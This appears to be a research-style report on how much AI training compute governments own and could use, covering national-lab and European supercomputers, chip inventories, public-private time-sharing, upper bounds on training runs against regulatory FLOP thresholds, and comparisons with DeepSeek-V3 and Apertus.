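Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reports that the project has produced a working prototype, named Chandler. It quotes Si Hammond of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, who expects a lasting need to train and retrain models on classified data. The team had prepared about 150 million tokens of Sandia's own documents for a first set, even fewer than in its share of the public papers. For now, such projects are limited more by the amount of suitable text than by the number of chips. The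 work still matters for any agreement that limits large training runs, because it shows that a government can train one model at several secure sites without moving the data, though so far only on a very small scale.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos also runs OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 GH200 chips. NNSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that Venado was running OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models on a classified network. Scientists from all three weapons laboratories can use them, for example to study how plutonium ages. OpenAI had already trained the models, and the laboratory uses Venado to answer questions with them. The announcement quotes Ian Buck of Nvidia calling the machine a "frontier AI factory", which readers could easily take to mean that it produces new models.

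Answering questions requires only the forward pass, which takes a third of the arithmetic that training does for each token. It also requires far fewer chips at once, because a copy of a finished model does not have to store gradients or running averages, and separate copies can serve different users without exchanging data. A machine can therefore run a model that would take it many years to train.

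## What hardware inventories and new purchases show

Most language models trained on public supercomputers used a small part of the machine, so their combined compute is a poor measure of how much hardware governments own. Inventories count hardware whether or not anyone has trained a language model on it. The best-known inventory, a dataset that Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025, covers 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

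### How Pilz and colleagues built their dataset

To count as an AI supercomputer, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1 per cent of the peak performance of the largest system at the time. In early 2019, about 280 chips of the type used in Oak Ridge's Summit were enough, but by the end of 2024 a new system needed the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). Many university clusters are too small to qualify.

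The team searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day period at a time, and ran separate searches for each country and year. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible systems, and the team checked these by hand. They added machines from existing lists, and two analysts searched for Chinese systems in Chinese.

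The TOP500 list, one of their main sources, gives the number of processor cores in a machine but not the number of chips, so the team divided the accelerator cores by the known number of cores per chip. The same method works for JUPITER, the German exascale machine. TOP500 (2026) lists 4,801,344 cores, and each GH200 chip counts as 204, so JUPITER has 23,536 chips. For Alps, the method gives 10,400 chips, 3 per cent fewer than the 10,752 in its largest section, perhaps because some nodes did not take part in the benchmark.

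To estimate a system's performance, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by the manufacturer's figure for each chip's peak 16-bit performance. The result is a theoretical maximum, well above what training runs achieve.

### The fall in the public share

Pilz and colleagues found that governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 15 per cent in 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The rest comes from systems with both public and private owners, and from private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

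According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of public systems grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private systems grew 2.7-fold. The ratio of private to public capacity therefore grew 1.5-fold a year, or about 11-fold over six years. At these rates, a public share of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent over that period, close to the share in the dataset.

The largest public machines also fell behind the largest private ones. Frontier was still the most powerful known AI supercomputer in June 2023. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus led, and the leading public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of its performance. Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus's hardware cost about $7 billion and El Capitan's $600 million.

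### Why the real public share is probably much lower

The dataset includes only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its coverage varies widely between owners, with an estimated 43 per cent of Meta's capacity, 10 per cent of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's. It includes less than 4 per cent of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself.

Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the systems missing from the dataset are mostly private. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the shift towards companies look smaller than it was. As a rough calculation, if the dataset has 15 per cent of the world's capacity, and public machines make up 15 per cent of that, the public machines in it hold about 2 per cent of the world total. If the researchers found only half of all public capacity, the true public share would be between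 4 and 5 per cent. It would be 15 per cent only if they had missed public machines as often as private ones, which is unlikely.

### Epoch AI's chip counts in 2026

Epoch AI has since tried a method that does not require finding each machine. It estimates how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold and then divides them among owners, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. By this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

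Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's capacity at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. A catch-all group that includes governments outside China, xAI, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses had less than a quarter.

The new estimates have no separate category for governments, so they are not a direct update to the 15 per cent figure. They also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which leaves out several large public machines, including Aurora, which uses Intel GPUs, and Fugaku, which uses Fujitsu processors.

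The largest public machines together equal roughly 160,000 H100s by nominal 16-bit peak, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's world total for the end of 2025. Aurora equals about 54,000, El Capitan 44,000, JUPITER 23,500, Frontier 14,600, Alps 10,800 and Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, about 10,000. Dozens of smaller public machines might double the total. Chinese state machines would add more, but nobody outside China knows how much. The public share now seems much more likely to be 1 to 3 per cent than 15.

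Even these estimates cover only who owns the chips, and often someone else uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing from cloud companies. In September 2026 Epoch AI added estimates of use, but only for five leading AI developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

### Public AI machines in December 2026

Governments have responded by buying machines with AI in mind. The table lists the main ones outside China, including several that do not exist yet.

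| Machine | Place | Chips | Status in December 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | about 23,500 Nvidia GH200 | running | European researchers and companies |
| ABCI 3.0 | Kashiwa, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | running | Japanese researchers and companies |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | running | British researchers, companies with government grants |
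| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | running | Energy Department projects, AMD, paying customers |
| Equinox | Argonne, US | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | in development | Energy Department researchers |
| Solstice | Argonne, US | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | announced, no date | Energy Department researchers, possibly companies |
| Doudna | Berkeley, US | Nvidia Vera Rubin | planned for late 2026 | researchers funded by the Energy Department |
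| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos, US | Nvidia Vera Rubin | planned | nuclear weapons laboratories, open research |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, US | AMD MI430X | planned for 2028 | researchers from many fields |
| Alice Recoque | France | AMD MI430X | ordered | European researchers and companies |
| FugakuNEXT | Kobe, Japan | Nvidia GPUs and Fujitsu processors | planned for about 2030 | Japanese researchers and companies |

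JUPITER is the largest of the machines already running. It reached 1 EFLOP/s on the TOP500 benchmark while drawing 15.8 megawatts, about half the power El Capitan uses. It belongs to EuroHPC, which had bought 12 supercomputers by June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). These machines are open to researchers and industry across Europe. Isambard-AI has less than a quarter as many chips as JUPITER, but Britain has reserved it largely for AI, so a team there competes for computing time with fewer researchers running climate models and physics simulations.

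The first four machines in the table have about 39,000 chips in total. Solstice would have two and a half times as many, and each would be faster. It would use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, which have about two and a half times the H100's peak 16-bit speed. In theoretical peak performance, Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s, more than the six public machines in the rough count above combined.

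Alice Recoque will be Europe's second exascale machine. EuroHPC and a consortium of participating countries are investing €544 million in it, BeBeez reports. The European Commission also wants to build several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and expects companies to pay much of the cost. Japan's plans are slower. RIKEN plans to use GPUs alongside CPUs in FugakuNEXT, whereas Fugaku has a CPU-only design that made it very slow at training language models.

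In June 2026, *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (Mujtaba, 2026) gave a much larger figure in its headline, a combined 800 exaflops of "AI compute" for the new machines. Reaching 800 exaflops would take about 800,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 40,000 Blackwell GPUs at the 4-bit sparse peak that Nvidia advertises. A total in exaflops is therefore almost useless unless the manufacturer also gives the precision or the number of chips.

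For Lux, the highest such figure is about 180 times the lowest. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists 40 exaflops for running AI models in 4-bit arithmetic, 20 for training them in 8-bit, and 0.317 for simulations in 64-bit. Lux reached 0.22 exaflops on the TOP500 benchmark.

### Delays to Lux, Equinox and Solstice

The U.S. Department of Energy announced in October 2025 that it would build Lux at record speed, and expected to deploy it in early 2026 (Department of Energy, 2025). In July 2026, StorageReview reported that Lux was still under construction, and AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October. Lux entered the TOP500 list at number 14 on 16 November, and a few days later Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live.

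Delays of this length are common for large machines, but this one matters for Lux because the department's main argument for the new way of buying computers was that it would be faster.

Equinox is behind schedule too. Its delivery was originally due in the first half of 2026, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's undated page *Genesis Mission* describes both Equinox and Solstice as "still in early stages of development". Argonne National Laboratory lists only Aurora, an older machine called Polaris and its inference service as current systems for the same programme. The top ten of the TOP500 list did not change in November 2026 either (TOP500, 2026), although owners of AI machines may not enter them.

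Solstice is much less certain. The department has given no completion date, and Lockwood writes that it is unclear who is paying for it, where it will be built and what research it is for. Its 100,000 GPUs alone would cost several billion dollars at ordinary prices, many times the cost of Frontier, so the government is unlikely to be paying for all of it in the usual way.

Argonne is also getting three smaller systems, Minerva, Janus and Tara. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes them as mainly for running trained models and teaching people to use such machines. An inventory would count their GPUs as AI capacity even though the systems aren't meant for large training runs.

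### Sharing the machines with companies

The government used to pay a manufacturer for a supercomputer, and scientists then applied for time on it. For the new machines, the Department of Energy and its commercial partners share the investment and the computing time. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) calls this "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships" that brings machines into service faster.

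Only Lux has detailed published terms. AMD is investing in the machine alongside the department, and Oak Ridge operates it. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility offers 3.5 million node-hours a year on Lux, equivalent to 400 nodes running continuously. Lux has more than 500 nodes, so the facility seems to have set aside about a fifth of the machine's time for maintenance, failures and other uses.

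Half of the node-hours go to the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for speeding up science with AI. With eight GPUs per node, that is 14 million GPU-hours a year, which is more than twice the recorded total for Apertus, and the chips are much faster. AMD and paying customers, public or private, get the other half. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its own products and will offer some to new partners.

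A customer has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours, or 1.4 million GPU-hours, over six months. That is nearly three times what the British government gave Cosine on Isambard-AI. The customer can use about 40 nodes for the whole period or 400 nodes for 18 days. Contracts can run for up to five years, and the customer does not have to publish the results.

A company could therefore train a commercial language model with no scientific purpose on a machine in a national laboratory. A treaty that exempted "public scientific supercomputers" from its limits on training runs would also exempt half of Lux. A rule based on the purpose of each run would avoid that problem, but inspectors would have to know what every job was doing. Some of that information already exists for this machine, because the facility approves each customer and records the node-hours used.

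The word "public" has become just as hard to apply. Pilz and colleagues count a machine with both public and private owners as neither public nor private, and they left such machines out when they compared the growth of the two sectors. If governments build mainly through partnerships, the public share in Pilz and colleagues' dataset could keep falling while scientists get more computing time. The published terms for Solstice and Equinox do not include a division of hours like the one for Lux, so the share of their computing time that will go to public use is unknown.

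Public researchers also work on private machines. As part of the Argonne agreement, Oracle gives the department's scientists immediate access to GPUs in its cloud. Lockwood notes that the department has also offered four of its sites to companies that want to build AI data centres and power plants. A private data centre on one of these sites would be close to a national laboratory but might not do any work for it.

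Epoch AI puts several planned Gulf projects in its mixed category, including the first 18,000 Blackwell GPUs for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030. It very roughly estimates that the finished campus will have the computing power of 20 million H100s, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. These are commercial data centres, and scientists would not apply for time on them as they do on Frontier. But a government that owns part of such a site may have more influence over large-scale AI training than one that owns an ordinary supercomputer.

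### Actual use, classified systems and Chinese machines

El Capitan is the largest public machine in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. The three nuclear weapons laboratories use it to maintain and modernise the American stockpile without underground tests, Newswise reports. Open research takes place on a smaller companion machine, Tuolumne, according to ScienceBlog. El Capitan was not bought to train language models, but an inventory still records its full 16-bit peak as AI capacity.

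The same applies to a lesser extent to every shared machine. Chip counts do not show what share of computing hours goes to language models, and most centres do not publish usage data that would show this.

Classified work is harder to assess, even when the machine is public. The Department of Energy announced Mission and Vision, and its *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) names the manufacturer and the chips, but the laboratories need not disclose which models they train on Mission. Intelligence agencies may have machines that appear on no list. Electricity use limits how much computing a government can hide, because a site the size of Colossus needs about 300 megawatts, but an existing military base could easily power a few thousand modern GPUs.

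Chinese machines are the largest gap, partly because some are missing from the TOP500 list. Pilz and colleagues also kept their method of finding Chinese systems secret, removed the systems' names and rounded the numbers to one significant figure. They did this because Chinese organisations have taken down web pages after foreign researchers cited them. Outsiders therefore cannot check individual Chinese entries.

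The team was unsure whether to count the processors in China's Sunway OceanLight as AI chips, but included the machine, which led their table in June 2021. It is also unclear whether to count the processors in LineShine, another Chinese machine, which has 45,360 of them using 42 megawatts. Lower-precision arithmetic made LineShine only 3.6 times as fast, compared with about nine times for El Capitan, so its first place on the TOP500 list overstates its value for training.

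The two estimates of China's share also differ. China had 15 per cent of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, whereas Epoch AI gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of that year. Part of the difference may be a real decline, but the methods are not the same. Epoch AI's category covers chips bought by Chinese customers, both private companies and state bodies, and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls. That would be enough for two machines the size of El Capitan, but only about half a per cent of the world's total.

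Plans are even less reliable than counts of existing machines. Pilz and colleagues excluded 113 systems because they were not yet running. In its database, Epoch AI guesses the performance of many planned sites from their announced power supply and completion year. Some entries are little more than rumours, such as a possible $200 billion Meta campus marked as unlikely. Solstice is better documented, but it adds nothing to what public researchers can train until its chips are installed.

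### Can governments keep pace?

Lockwood thinks they cannot. He worked at one of the Department of Energy's computing centres before joining Microsoft, so he knows both sides but had a stake in one. His main argument is about incentives. If a government machine arrives late, a scientist waits another six or twelve months for a record-breaking simulation. In the AI industry, companies make fortunes from being a few months ahead, so their customers and investors push much harder.

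He adds several practical reasons. Governments choose sites partly for political reasons, while companies can build wherever they find enough land, power and cooling. Public budgets can swing by 8 per cent from year to year, which makes it hard to keep partners and skilled staff. He also remarks that 50 megawatts sounds like a lot to a government but not to industry. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora each draw less than 40 megawatts during the TOP500 benchmark. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

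Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. At that rate, the industry spends the price of El Capitan about every five hours. A government could afford to match one large company cluster, but matching the whole industry would require a budget on the scale of a major country's military spending.

Lockwood concludes that governments should focus on work that companies neglect, such as high-precision simulation, AI for science, and the safety and security of AI systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants governments to build their own general-purpose models as an alternative to corporate ones. Lockwood likes the idea in principle but thinks practical obstacles rule it out. Matt Hourihan, a research policy analyst, argues that the United States should invest in its national laboratories to compete with China. Lockwood replies that American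 AI advanced without much help from government investment, so copying China's approach may not work.

This last reply is too strong as a general rule. Companies built the leading language models, but Frontier was the most powerful known AI supercomputer for about two years, and its owners used it mainly for other science. This history shows that owning the largest machine is not enough without the data, staff and uninterrupted time that a company would devote to training a language model. It does not show that a publicly funded attempt to train a leading model would fail, because the United States has never made one.

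People who build sovereign models, which a country controls itself, mostly have a different goal. Apertus, TildeOpen and the weapons laboratories' Chandler all serve needs that the leading companies neglect or cannot meet. A public machine has to be large enough to meet those needs, but it matters much less whether it is a tenth or a hundredth the size of the largest private one.

Governments seem persuaded by this argument. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Washington think tank CNAS, shows that governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of the projects it tracks, and models 32 per cent. But announcing a project is easier than delivering it, and a government can train a model on rented hardware, as Germany did with Soofi S.

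The sovereign approach is vulnerable because users compare models by what they can do. If leading models become much better at Latvian or at handling Swiss administrative documents, users may abandon a weaker model despite its good open data and local control. Public developers can narrow the gap by building on companies' open models, but they then depend on those companies to keep releasing them.

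Solstice is the best test of whether partnerships can change the trend. Its 16-bit peak would be about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly six times El Capitan's. The performance of the leading public machines has grown 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach Solstice's level in mid-2027. Pilz and colleagues project that the largest AI supercomputer overall will reach about 10²¹ FLOP/s by then. Solstice would have a quarter of that, close to El Capitan's 22 per cent of Colossus in 2025. Even if Solstice, the largest American purchase so far, opens in 2027 and scientists get all of its time, public machines would still be about as far behind as they were in 2025.

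## How large a model these machines could train

Comparing a public machine with a legal threshold or a company's model requires converting the machine's speed into training compute. An upper bound is the speed a team measured during training, scaled up to the whole machine and multiplied by the number of seconds in 90 days. This assumes that one project has every chip and that nothing breaks. Ninety days is a fair length because outside estimates for the largest company runs are usually three to four months, according to the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

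Ninety days have 7.776 million seconds. For Alps, with the speed per chip from the Apertus tests, the calculation is:

10,752 chips × 3.04 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 7.776 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table does the same for five other machines.

| Machine | Source of the speed | Whole-machine speed (FLOP/s) | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Parameters, at 20 tokens each | Parameters, at 200 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
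| Jean Zay, A100 section in 2022 | BLOOM run | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²³ | 64 billion | 20 billion |
| New Generation Sunway | BaGuaLu test | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 280 billion | 87 billion |
| Alps | Apertus scaling tests | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 460 billion | 150 billion |
| Frontier | trillion-parameter test | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 550 billion | 170 billion |
| Aurora | AERIS weather model | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 810 billion | 260 billion |
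| Solstice (not built) | 35% of the chips' peak | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 trillion | 750 billion |

The last two columns come from solving the 6ND formula for N. With r training tokens per parameter, C = 6rN², so N = √(C/(6r)). Dash and colleagues cite studies in which models kept learning as the ratio rose from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. A team that wants the largest possible model would stay near 20, and one that wants a model that takes less compute to run would go to 200 or beyond, as the Apertus developers did. For a mixture of experts, the columns give the number of active parameters, and the total could be ten or twenty times higher.

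The speeds in the table are not equally reliable. Only those for Alps and Jean Zay come from language model training runs that lasted months. The Sunway and Frontier speeds come from short tests, and Frontier's is scaled up from a test on 4 per cent of the machine. Aurora's comes from a weather model trained with batches more than 100 times too large for a language model. The reported speeds for Jean Zay and probably Frontier also count the computation used to recompute activations. Excluding it lowers their bounds to about 3.5 × 10²³ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively.

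The totals for JUPITER and El Capitan are harder to estimate. JUPITER has the same chips as Alps, and at the same speed per chip it would deliver 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. For El Capitan, the closest available measurement is the three weapons laboratories' test on 64 chips of the same type, which works out to about 194 trillion useful operations per second per chip. At that speed, the bound for El Capitan's roughly 44,500 chips would be 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. At the 32 per cent utilisation of the Frontier test, the bound would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

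At the speeds in the table, Aurora would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days, Frontier in 25 and Alps in 35. The Sunway machine would need 98 days. None of them could reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days, but Aurora would reach it in 113, which is still within the usual length of a large company training run.

The bound on training compute for Alps is slightly above the estimate for GPT-4, Frontier's is close to the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B, and Aurora's is slightly above the estimate for GPT-4.5. In theory, the best public machines could have trained the largest models of 2023 to early 2025. But Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is six times Aurora's bound.

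### Checking the figure for Solstice

Solstice, which still has no completion date, would be the first public machine whose estimated training compute falls well within the range of leading runs. That estimate depends entirely on the peak speed assumed for each chip, and published figures for that speed differ by a factor of eight.

NVIDIA lists a sparse peak of 360,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, or 5,000 trillion per GPU. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 2,500 trillion per GPU for dense matrices, which is the right figure for training. At 35 per cent utilisation, 100,000 GPUs would deliver 8.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

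An estimate nearer 6 × 10²⁶ operations is just as defensible. Solstice would deliver 6.0 × 10²⁶ at the 31 per cent utilisation that Apertus reached, and some versions of the Blackwell chip have a lower peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second. Soofi S, the German mixture of experts and the only one of the publicly funded models trained on Blackwell, was slower still, averaging about 560 trillion useful operations per second per GPU. At that speed Solstice would deliver 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and would still cross the American threshold in three weeks.

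Solstice's advertised speed is not useful for this estimate. NVIDIA (2025) promised a combined 2,200 exaflops from Solstice and its smaller companion Equinox, or 20,000 trillion operations per second per GPU, which matches the chip's sparse 4-bit peak. Using that speed in the formula would give 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Solstice. Training in 8-bit arithmetic is a more realistic way to raise the total, because the dense 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, though real runs gain less than a factor of two.

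A run that used all of Solstice would also need an enormous amount of text. At 200 tokens per parameter, the 750-billion-parameter model in the table would take 150 trillion tokens, ten times what the Swiss team collected for Apertus.

### From the upper bound to a realistic run

Alps is the best machine for working down from the bound, since the result can be checked against Apertus.

| Step | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
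|---|---|
| All 10,752 chips at the tested speed | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4,096 chips, the most that Apertus used | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 per cent lost to start-up, checkpoints and stalls | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B, actual training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The largest reduction comes from the project's share of the machine, which was at most 38 per cent. The developers recorded the 30 per cent loss for the larger Apertus 1.5 model. It may be too high for the original run, which took about three months even though it used only 2,048 chips for the first 4.4 trillion tokens. Still, the calculation gives roughly a quarter of the bound, which is close to the real figure.

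If the Swiss centre had given Apertus every chip in Alps, the model would have trained only about twice as fast as on 4,096 chips, by a simple estimate. In strong-scaling tests with the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens, Coles and colleagues kept about 80 per cent efficiency on 4,096 chips. The estimate assumes that each training step consists of a fixed delay and a computing time that shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. At 80 per cent efficiency, the delay is a quarter of the computing time. With 2.6 times as many chips, the delay would rise to 66 per cent of the computing time, and efficiency would fall to about 60 per cent. This would lower the bound from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger batch would recover some of the lost efficiency, within the limits that also apply on Frontier.

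More chips also mean more failures. If chips on Alps failed at the same rate as in the BLOOM run, a job using all 10,752 would have a failure every three to six hours. With the best checkpoint interval, the share of time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work is about √(2S/M), where S is the time a checkpoint takes and M is the average time between failures. For 30-second checkpoints and a failure every four hours, that share is 6 per cent. If each restart took another 15 minutes, that would add 6 per cent more. The Swiss engineers reduced the time lost to saving and repeated work by writing checkpoints in the background during training, which slowed training only slightly.

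These two items add up to a loss of about 12 per cent, well short of the 30 per cent recorded for Apertus 1.5. Slow nodes, network faults and storage problems presumably account for much of the rest. If the whole machine also lost 30 per cent, it would deliver 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, about half the bound and twice the compute used to train Apertus.

Such a run would take 23 million GPU-hours, a quarter of what the GH200 section can offer in a year. Apertus probably used less than a tenth of that annual capacity. Much of the displaced science could wait three months, with some harm to students and to projects with fixed funding, but Alps also has a platform for weather prediction, and forecasts can't be postponed. When other high-priority work occupied most of Alps, the centre kept Apertus running on a small number of nodes. A government that wanted the full bound would have to give the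 training run most of the machine and limit every other project to what remained.

The 90 days also exclude preparation. Coles and colleagues put the core of the Apertus campaign at roughly eight months, including data preparation, tests and the later training stages.

If a project got 38 per cent of Frontier or Aurora for three months, as Apertus did on Alps, and suffered the same losses, it would have about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute on Frontier or 2 × 10²⁵ on Aurora. The Aurora figure is about the compute used to train GPT-4. No documented language model project has had close to that share of either machine for that long, and a single large model would train less efficiently on them than Apertus did on Alps, because both have many more chips and each chip is slower.

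### DeepSeek-V3 took fewer GPU-hours than Apertus

Equal compute can produce models of different quality, so compute is an imperfect measure of what a public machine can achieve. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a clear example. DeepSeek pretrained the 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, ranks it above Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time.

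Apertus came out nine months after DeepSeek-V3. In its developers' tests, it trailed Qwen2.5-72B in every category except common sense. This compares Apertus with DeepSeek-V3 only indirectly, but the gap is large.

| | Apertus 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 70 billion | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
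| Training compute (6ND) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | over 6 million | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Useful operations per second per GPU | about 304 trillion | about 330 trillion | about 340 trillion |

The GPU-hours for the two company models come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The last row of the table is a reason to believe them. Dividing the formula's compute by the reported hours gives a speed per GPU that is ordinary for this generation of chips. Also, 2,048 GPUs running for 55 days come to 2.7 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the reported total.

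All three teams got similar speeds from each chip, so most of DeepSeek's saving came from the design of the model. DeepSeek's model used about half as many parameters per token as Apertus and about an eleventh as many as the largest Llama. Its 671 billion total parameters still gave it plenty of room to store what it learned.

Large mixture-of-experts models are hard to run at full speed. Two attempts on Frontier reached about 5 and 17 per cent of the chips' peak speed, because tokens had to travel between nodes in every layer. DeepSeek's engineers reached about 33 per cent of the 16-bit peak over slower links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the software they used, including a pipeline schedule that overlaps communication with computation, special code for all-to-all exchanges between nodes, and training in 8-bit arithmetic. At 17 per cent of peak, training DeepSeek-V3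 on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs would take about a year.

Public supercomputers with Nvidia chips had enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's speed, the 4,096 chips used to train Apertus could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in 28 days. JUPITER, MareNostrum 5, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 also have enough suitable chips. The public projects lacked the design, the data and people with experience of both.

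The Swiss team chose an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, a reasonable choice for a machine that had never run such a job. The team also followed stricter data rules than most companies and skipped reinforcement learning. Coles and colleagues were still evaluating how well mixtures of experts would run on Alps when they wrote their account.

Specialist staff can matter as much as chips. Apertus uses an unusual activation function, a small calculation inside each layer, which stopped the training program from compiling with some software versions. An engineer at the computing centre had to write low-level GPU code to fix the problem, and the team then made that step about 20 per cent faster. A centre without such staff would have had to give up the function or lose weeks.

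The 2.8 million hours cover only the final training of DeepSeek-V3, so a public team trying to match it would need a much larger allocation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company and that money never had been.

### Better methods on the same machine

A supercomputer keeps the same chips for years while training methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the pace. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about four, and a study of prices for open models found about three.

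If a project on Alps can count on 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and training efficiency triples each year, the same allocation would be equivalent to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of today's training after one year and 6 × 10²⁵ after two. It would still count as 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the European threshold. A limit written in FLOP therefore becomes looser every year for any machine that stays below it.

A public team benefits only from published methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, roughly measured the gains from such methods. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly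 independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, which is noticeably less than the other estimates.

The result may not carry over to large runs. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what a project on Alps could get. Patel and Han think careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from poorer text too. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by preventing instability and saving memory, which made very large runs possible, and that a test on small models cannot measure this benefit.

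Progress inside companies may be faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The loss is log-perplexity on part of OpenAI's own code, and it falls as a model gives higher probability to the correct next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by 2 per cent a year and now rises by 17 per cent.

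The loss depends on the compute and data each model received as well as on its algorithms, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these effects, so they do not show how much of the change came from better algorithms. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had a large stock of unused computing capacity to scale into. If so, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also raises the possibility that the curve is an artefact of measurement, but thinks this unlikely.

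The cause matters for public projects because extra compute at OpenAI doesn't help a team using Alps, and new algorithms help it only once they leak or someone else rediscovers them. Until then, faster progress inside the companies widens the gap between what a public team and a company can do with the same number of operations.
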